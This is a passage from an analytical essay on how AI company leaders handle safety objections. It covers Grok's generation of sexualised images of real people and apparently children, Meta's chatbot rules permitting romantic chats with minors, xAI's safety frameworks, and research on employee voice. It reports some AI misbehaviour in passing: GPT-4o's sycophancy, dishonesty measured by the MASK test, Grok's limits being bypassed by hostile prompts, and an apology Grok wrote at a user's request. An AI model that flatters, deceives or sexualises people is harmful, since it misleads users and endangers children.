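In August 2025 Musk publicly defended Grok's sexually explicit "spicy mode" by arguing that such content had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed. When the trend for bikini images began, he reposted some of himself and others. Staff therefore probably knew that he wanted fewer restrictions. No published document shows that he ordered the removal of a particular safeguard, or who approved adding the editing tools to X in December.

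Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can have a system check whether an image contains a child and make the model more cautious if it does. But this slows answers, takes more computing power and blocks some harmless requests. A chief executive could reasonably refuse a filter that blocked too many holiday photographs, but having no effective filter on requests to undress strangers is much harder to defend, especially after the teams responsible had reported the danger.

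### What xAI said and corrected

On 1 January an xAI employee responded to a complaint by saying that the team was looking into tighter safeguards. An apology circulated the next day, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok, not the company, had written it at a user's request. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although xAI's model was producing the images.

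xAI next limited image generation to paying users, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for all users on X, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The *Post* found that people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

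Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. That denial is narrower than the accusation, since a child can be sexualised without being naked. Musk also said that Grok refused to make anything illegal, and that when hostile prompts bypassed its limits, xAI fixed the fault immediately.

The correction took more than two weeks. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced 23,000 images that appeared to show children in 11 days. At that rate, each extra day meant about 2,100 more. Musk could presumably have had the feature switched off in an afternoon. During those weeks he celebrated Grok's rise in the app rankings, and its average daily downloads were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December.

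Pressure from outside the company was more effective than the earlier warnings from within. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove Grok and X from their app stores. SpaceX later had to warn prospective shareholders about the risk from Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes in its stock market filing, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an OECD monitoring site, adds that the company had reserved over $500 million for possible litigation losses.

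### Who decides under xAI's safety framework

xAI (2025) dated a new edition of its safety framework 30 December, in the middle of the episode. The document deals with large-scale violence, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so sexualised images fell outside its release tests. It does treat X as part of the company's safety work, on the reasoning that the public can see Grok's answers there and xAI can respond quickly to problems. This makes the public the testers of a model that is already in use.

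xAI (2026) replaced that edition on 30 June. The new one is stricter in some ways. It covers large-scale manipulation, and it makes an acceptable level of risk a condition for developing a model as well as for releasing it. It is vaguer in others.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Numerical limits, though expected benefits may outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark | Each risk and the overall risk must be "acceptable" |
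| Dangerous biology and chemistry questions | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Dishonesty on a test called MASK | Fewer than 1 answer in 2 | No figure |
| Staff reports | Anonymous reports of breaches, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" listed as one source of information about incidents |
| Person or body that decides | Not named | Not named |

The old limits were crude, since a model could lie in 49 per cent of the MASK test's cases and still pass. But an employee could compare a result with a number and say that the model had failed, whereas whoever makes the decision can choose what counts as "acceptable". Both editions assign risks to "risk owners" without identifying them or specifying whom they report to or whether they can stop a release. Musk can presumably make any decision he wants, but the framework does not identify who makes the others.

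SB 53 still requires an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, so dropping the promise about anonymous reports does not necessarily leave staff unprotected. But that channel would have been of little use to someone worried about the image generator.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Musk's staff reportedly warned about a danger and got no effective response. At Meta, the staff whose job was to review the chatbots' rules had approved the dangerous part in writing.

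In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a racist argument about intelligence on request, and to write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer.

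According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so this evidence is stronger than most of what is known about xAI. It does not show that Zuckerberg read or approved the rules.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He said the company's policies prohibited content that sexualised children, though he admitted that it had enforced them inconsistently. But contractors who rate a model's answers follow the examples they are given, so if the training guide allows something that a general policy forbids, the guide has more influence on what the model learns.

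Meta removed the passages on children only after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the new version. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg and ordered the company to preserve its records for an investigation (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Senator Ed Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots as early as September 2023, complained that Meta had left the rules in place until they became public.

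Several departments signed these rules, so dividing the approval among them was not enough to catch the problem. Each may have assumed that another had examined the passages on children, or may have checked the document only for its own purposes. Or they may have discussed the passages and accepted them. A reviewer responsible only for children's safety, with the right to refuse approval, would have had less reason to let them through.

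### The New Mexico filings

AI companions are chatbots with a personality that users can befriend or flirt with. In early 2024, Meta's child safety staff objected to companions that could have romantic or sexual exchanges with minors, and to companions that posed as minors for adult users, according to internal documents reported by Reuters. The documents became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of failing to protect children on its platforms.

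According to the filings, Zuckerberg twice decided against his staff's advice. He wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, according to notes of a meeting. In a later message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the product's managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

The same documents contain evidence in his favour. They record that he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from engaging romantically with companions that posed as minors. Meta relied on these passages in its reply and accused the state of selecting documents to give a misleading picture. Shortly before the documents came out, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

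All of this evidence comes from one party's filing, and much of it is employees' summaries of what Zuckerberg thought. The message about parental controls is particularly hard to assess, because a product manager can end an argument by saying that the chief executive has decided, and few colleagues at a company like Meta would check. The staff may have been overruled by Zuckerberg himself or by someone citing a decision he hadn't made, which his control of the company made easy to do.

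### The Muse delay and the speed of one decision

Zuckerberg has also used his control to hold a product back. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported that he said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He said this in the days after Amodei called for the industry to pace its development, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The delay counts in his favour, since Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had a strong commercial reason to release the model. But he is the only source for the reason he gave, which supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves. He did not say who had raised the concerns. The delay shows that safety staff can influence him if they found a fault and he accepted their advice, but it shows little about their influence if he noticed the fault himself or the model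 was late anyway.

A founder with majority control can stop a release without persuading a board, a partner or investors, and he can reject his staff's objections just as quickly. The result therefore depends on what he hears and how much he cares about it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a safety team of two or three people can do little to raise the probability that he is informed. A larger team would help only if he read its reports and did not regard its work as censorship.

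Voting control alone does not explain how the two companies behave. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, although both founders had firm control throughout. Either founder could have limited his own authority in advance, for instance by amending his company's safety framework to include a limit applied by a named safety official and a promise to announce every exception. He could still overrule the official, but he would have to do so publicly and might face a fine under SB 53.

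## How a leader's style affects staff who object

If voting control does not explain why xAI and Meta treat safety differently, Musk's and Zuckerberg's leadership styles may be part of the reason. Employees learn whether objecting is worthwhile by seeing how a chief executive reacts to colleagues who object. Organisational psychologists have studied this mostly in ordinary workplaces such as restaurants, factories and hospitals, and their results suggest how much a leader's style might matter at an AI company.

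### Leadership styles, voice and psychological safety

Researchers usually measure leadership style by asking employees to rate their manager's behaviour. AHRQ PSNet's *Safety leadership* (2013) defines a transformational leader as one who inspires people to pursue the organisation's goals. Such a leader presents an appealing vision, sets an example, takes an interest in each person's concerns and encourages fresh thinking. A transactional leader defines tasks, watches for errors and rewards people who meet expectations. A directive leader makes the decisions and gives instructions, while a participative one consults staff or shares the decision with them. One person can combine styles, for instance by inspiring testers with the importance of their work and giving them a strict checklist.

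An employee uses "voice" when they voluntarily raise a concern or proposal with someone inside the organisation who seems able to act on it. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, which summarises a review of 158 papers, notes that this definition excludes talk among colleagues of equal rank and whistleblowing to outsiders. Balesni used voice when he posted a proposal in a Slack channel that OpenAI's chief scientist could read, but a message to METR, an outside organisation, would not count.

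Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting the boss. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) distinguishes it from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree. A company whose founders have worked together for years, like Anthropic, could therefore have plenty of trust but few challenges to its strategy.

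### How much leaders affect speaking up

Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company, measuring their psychological safety and their "learning behaviour", which included asking for help, discussing errors and trying things out. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated their own learning, but 35 per cent when outside observers rated it. The observers' figure is the better guide, because a contented team may rate itself highly on everything.

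She also found that teams with enough information, resources and rewards felt clearly safer. The effect of coaching by the team's leader narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant in a separate analysis of 427 individual responses. Resources therefore mattered as well as the leader's manner. At OpenAI, repeated refusals of computing power could have discouraged the Superalignment team even if executives delivered them politely.

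In her interviews, some employees did not feel safe raising problems. One complained that his team's leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". Some members of another team did not want to question their project because they feared a reprimand from management.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, looked more directly at who speaks up to a manager. They surveyed 3,149 employees of a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Staff spoke up more to managers who were open to their ideas. Transformational leadership was also associated with speaking up in the first study, but not in the second, which controlled for how much people had spoken up before. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* concludes that announcing an open-door policy is different from behaving in a way that welcomes objections.

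Two other studies help gauge the size of the effect. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* examined neonatal intensive care staff. Chen and Chen (2026), in *A meta-analytic structural equation modeling analysis of the relationship between voice behavior*, combined 11 Taiwanese studies.

| Study | People | Variation in voice linked to leaders' behaviour |
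|---|---|---|
| Detert and Burris, first study | 3,149 restaurant employees | 6 per cent, beyond other factors |
| Detert and Burris, second study | 223 shift managers | 2 per cent, beyond other factors and earlier voice |
| *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* | Neonatal intensive care staff | 3.5 per cent |
| Chen and Chen | More than 1,000 people in 11 studies | 21 per cent (a correlation of 0.463, squared) |

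The highest figure is a simple correlation, so it includes the effects of other differences between employees, such as confidence. Chen and Chen suggest that influence may also run the other way, because employees who speak up constructively may bring out more inspiring behaviour in their leaders. Judging by the lower figures, which are more cautious estimates, a leader's behaviour has a real but modest effect.

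The effect could be larger or smaller at an AI company. Detert and Burris thought openness might matter more where people cannot leave as easily as restaurant workers, who can take their skills to another restaurant. Leading AI researchers can also change employers, as Leike did, but unvested shares may tie them to a company. Detert and Burris also found that openness had a stronger effect on employees with better performance ratings. If this holds at AI companies, a dismissive executive may silence the employees whose warnings are most worth hearing.

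### Inspiration and clear rules

Research on workplace safety separates compliance, which means following the rules, from participation, which means doing more than the rules require. An AI tester complies by running every required test and participates by reporting a strange answer that no test covers. Sharon Clarke's 2013 meta-analysis, which statistically combined earlier studies, covered both. According to the consultancy blog post *Safety beliefs, standards, leadership & performance* (2014), her results suggest that transformational leadership is better for participation and active transactional leadership is better for compliance.

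Later meta-analyses disagree about which style matters more. *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with 104,364 people and found that task-oriented leadership contributed most to safety overall, followed by attention to relationships. The category that includes transformational leadership ranked first on none of the seven safety measures. *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (Haskayne School of Business, 2022) offers the explanation that a task-oriented leader tells people clearly what to do, while an inspiring message can be ambiguous.

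Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces*, analysed 102 studies with 107,109 people and reached the opposite conclusion, that transformational leadership contributed most. Its correlation with safety performance was 0.24, against 0.19 for transactional leadership, so each accounted for only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation. But they included only employees' reports of their own behaviour, not accident records. Lyubykh and colleagues covered a wider range of outcomes and found signs that this kind of self-report, together with selective publication, distorts results in the field, so their conclusion deserves somewhat more weight.

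This suggests that an AI company executive who specifies which test results will stop a release may do more for safety than one who speaks movingly about catastrophe. The testers who found GPT-4o's update "slightly off" had no such rule to rely on.

Li and colleagues also report that under autocratic leaders, who decide alone, employees complied more (a correlation of 0.26) but participated less (−0.19). Lower participation would be a serious problem in AI, where people keep finding dangers that no rule covers. But the figures come from only two samples with 794 people, and other entries in the same table are hard to believe. For example, destructive leadership correlates positively with compliance (0.54) but negatively with overall safety performance.

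*Divergent effects of transformational leadership on safety compliance* found that transformational leaders, who lead by inspiring employees, affected compliance with safety rules in two opposing ways. Employees felt an obligation to the leader, which made them follow the rules more closely, but they also became more tolerant of risk, which made them follow the rules less. Staff who deeply believe in a founder's mission might likewise work hard on safeguards but accept risks for the mission that they would refuse elsewhere.

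### Speaking up and being heeded

An employee can feel safe to object and still have no influence. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) studied cockpit recordings from 172 aviation accidents between 1962 and 2018, examining the three turns of conversation after someone raised a safety concern. Psych Safety's *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* reports that someone raised a concern in all but two of the accidents. The recordings come only from accidents, so they can't show how often a warning prevented one, but they show that a warning is often not enough.

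*Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) uses the term "safety listening" for the response to someone who calls for action to prevent harm. A manager who is rude to a tester but delays the release has listened in the sense that matters for safety, though the tester might prefer a manager who thanks them warmly and changes nothing.

Staff who challenge a policy are also at a disadvantage compared with those who support it. The Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* describes 2012 research by Ethan Burris that included a study of managers in 281 restaurants. Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers and endorsed their ideas less often. Safety staff's job includes challenging other people's plans, so they may get worse ratings for doing it well.

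It also matters who receives a warning. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, distinguished speaking up to superiors from speaking up to peers. OpenAI's Model Behavior team discussed GPT-4o's sycophancy in a Slack channel, which could have helped its members agree on the problem, but a discussion among colleagues does not oblige an executive to answer.

### What stops AI practitioners

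Interviews with people who work on AI ethics and software point to obstacles that a friendlier manager alone could not remove. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The interviewees described unclear accountability, incentives that conflicted with responsible AI work, and companies that acted mainly in response to outside pressure. They wanted their organisations to anticipate harm and include effects on society when judging results. Some had begun to benefit from company-wide frameworks and structural support.

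*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They faced three main barriers. Product launches took priority, ethical benefits were hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

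All three barriers appear in OpenAI's history. GPT-4o had a fixed launch date and favourable user data, and the company repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. Similar barriers existed at other companies, so Altman's personality is probably not their main cause.

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves, which ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Many engineers could not resolve the problems they recognised, because their position was insecure or their organisation's incentives favoured the project. The researchers concluded that engineers need collective power as well as training in ethics. This is consistent with events at Google, where a large protest in 2018 helped end a military contract.

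Interviews like these are useful for learning how an obstacle works, but they cannot establish how common it is. People who had a bad experience may be more willing to take part, and the researchers did not hear the managers' side of each dispute. None of the three studies measured a chief executive's style, although a chief executive could change most of the obstacles they describe.

### Altman on safety researchers and the Pentagon

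Altman was unusually direct about his differences with safety staff in an April 2026 *New Yorker* profile based on more than 100 interviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports how he explained the departure of so many safety researchers: his "vibes don't really fit" with much of the traditional thinking about AI safety.

The remark is candid, and a chief executive can disagree with a school of thought without ignoring safety. But it leaves out the specific reasons former employees gave, such as Leike's complaint about computing power. It also suggests to safety researchers that they may have to overcome a difference in outlook before he considers their evidence.

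The profile also covers employees who raised concerns about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. Altman told them they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of an invasion of Venezuela, then said, "You don't get to weigh in on that." He may have meant only that OpenAI's staff cannot choose a government's military operations, which is a defensible view in a democracy. But employees can accept this and still object to their company's decision to supply the military. If Altman meant to exclude that objection too, he was refusing to discuss one of OpenAI's own objectives.

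He defended his changes of position by saying that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes, but he works in a field where "things change extremely quickly". The Decoder contrasts this defense with his 2019 warning that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release in full, because OpenAI later gave the public far more capable models. It is sensible to change one's mind after learning that a danger was smaller than expected, but employees can check such an explanation only if the leader said beforehand what evidence would change his mind.

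According to The Decoder, a former board member described Altman as eager to please yet indifferent to the consequences of possible deception. If that is accurate, his style could encourage people to speak up while misleading them about his response, whereas a blunt leader at least lets employees know they have lost the argument. Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things describes the same problem.

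### How the other four respond

Amodei's reply to Coxon is the clearest example of one of the five leaders treating a public critic as reasonable, though he did not accept Coxon's remedy. He defended dropping the pause commitment on the grounds that Anthropic needed flexibility, which is fairly close to Altman's argument. He had once been an objector at OpenAI, but he could leave to start a competitor, which few employees can do.

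Hassabis is the hardest to assess, because Google's executives made or announced several of the decisions that DeepMind's staff opposed. He did defend Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its pledge on weapons. In a company blog post, he and the Google executive James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead its development. They addressed how the world had changed since 2018, but did not give DeepMind's staff a new limit to replace the pledge. Little is publicly known about how he answered individual objectors such as Turner.

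Musk has been more openly confrontational. In November 2022, soon after he bought Twitter, he emailed employees telling them to commit to being "extremely hardcore" or leave with three months' severance pay. The message concerned working hours and performance more than safety, but it showed staff how he might treat a refusal. The mostly anonymous accounts of his anger about "over-censoring" at xAI fit this pattern. When xAI tightened Grok's safeguards, he is not known to have publicly admitted that his staff had been right.

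The New Mexico filings describe Zuckerberg as making concessions in some decisions about chatbots and refusing them in others. He has also reversed a major public position on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2024 he called it "the path forward", but a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta also had a commercial interest in keeping its best models to itself.

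Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have different manners, but each justified giving up an earlier commitment by pointing to changed circumstances. An employee who relied on such a commitment would probably care more about how easily the leader could withdraw it than about how graciously he explained himself.

### What style adds to ownership and competition

Comparing the same leader at different times helps separate style from other causes. Altman led OpenAI both when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. His personality is unlikely to have changed much in the 17 months between these decisions. The formal test results, the new rule on misbehaviour and the serious incidents that preceded the second decision better explain the different outcomes.

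Pichai led Google both when staff successfully opposed Project Maven and when they failed to stop the Pentagon agreement. His style explains the different outcomes less than two other factors do: the protest against the agreement was weaker, and competitors had similar contracts.

Leadership style may explain part of the difference between xAI and Meta. But Meta is also much older and has large legal and policy departments, while xAI had a tiny safety team. Musk's choices probably influenced the size of that team, so his style may have had some of its effect through hiring.

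A leader's style is difficult to separate from his power to appoint people. A leader who dislikes objections can hire agreeable managers, and within a few years he may seem tolerant because nobody objects. A leader who welcomes objections can seem to run a troubled company because his staff report more problems. Edmondson's research in hospitals found that some nursing teams discussed medication errors openly while others kept them quiet, so fewer reported errors did not necessarily mean better care.

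A leader's style probably matters most when the evidence is uncertain and no rule applies. A tester with a vague worry about a chatbot's personality has to decide whether to mention it, and an executive who hears it has to decide whether to ask for another week. If a test has already crossed a fixed limit, or the directors can stop the release, the outcome depends less on either person's temperament.

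### Why five leaders cannot settle the question

The number of cases is far too small for a statistical answer. With five leaders, a correlation between style and safety would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 for transformational leadership. A study would need about 130 independent leaders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relationship of that size, and more to account for ownership, competition and company size.

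The public evidence is also uneven. OpenAI's leaders have had to testify in court and its staff have spoken extensively to reporters, while many of DeepMind's disputes may have stayed private. Interviews show how a leader wants to appear, and leaks often come from people who lost an argument. If a chief executive accepts a warning and the company fixes the model, the public may never hear about it.

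Researchers could get better evidence by repeating Edmondson's approach with many teams within each company, surveying them anonymously several times a year. Teams in the same company share a chief executive and owners, so differences between them would reveal more about their direct managers. When a team got a new manager, researchers could compare the change in how much its members spoke up with the change in similar teams that kept the same manager. The handover from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu in August 2026 would have been a good opportunity, provided someone had collected answers beforehand.

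Companies could also keep a record of every serious safety objection, including who received it, the evidence for it, what the recipient decided and what happened afterwards. Outside assessors could examine a random sample, so that they would consider objections that were accepted quietly as well as those that led to resignations. They would need to check, perhaps through confidential interviews, whether people had kept some concerns out of the record.

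A company could study some questions by experiment. It could randomly choose which release reviews begin with the testers' written judgements and which begin with an executive's opinion. If testers raised more doubts when they wrote first, the company would know that its leaders' views were influencing them. It could then check whether the extra doubts made any difference by comparing how often each kind of review led to further tests or changes.
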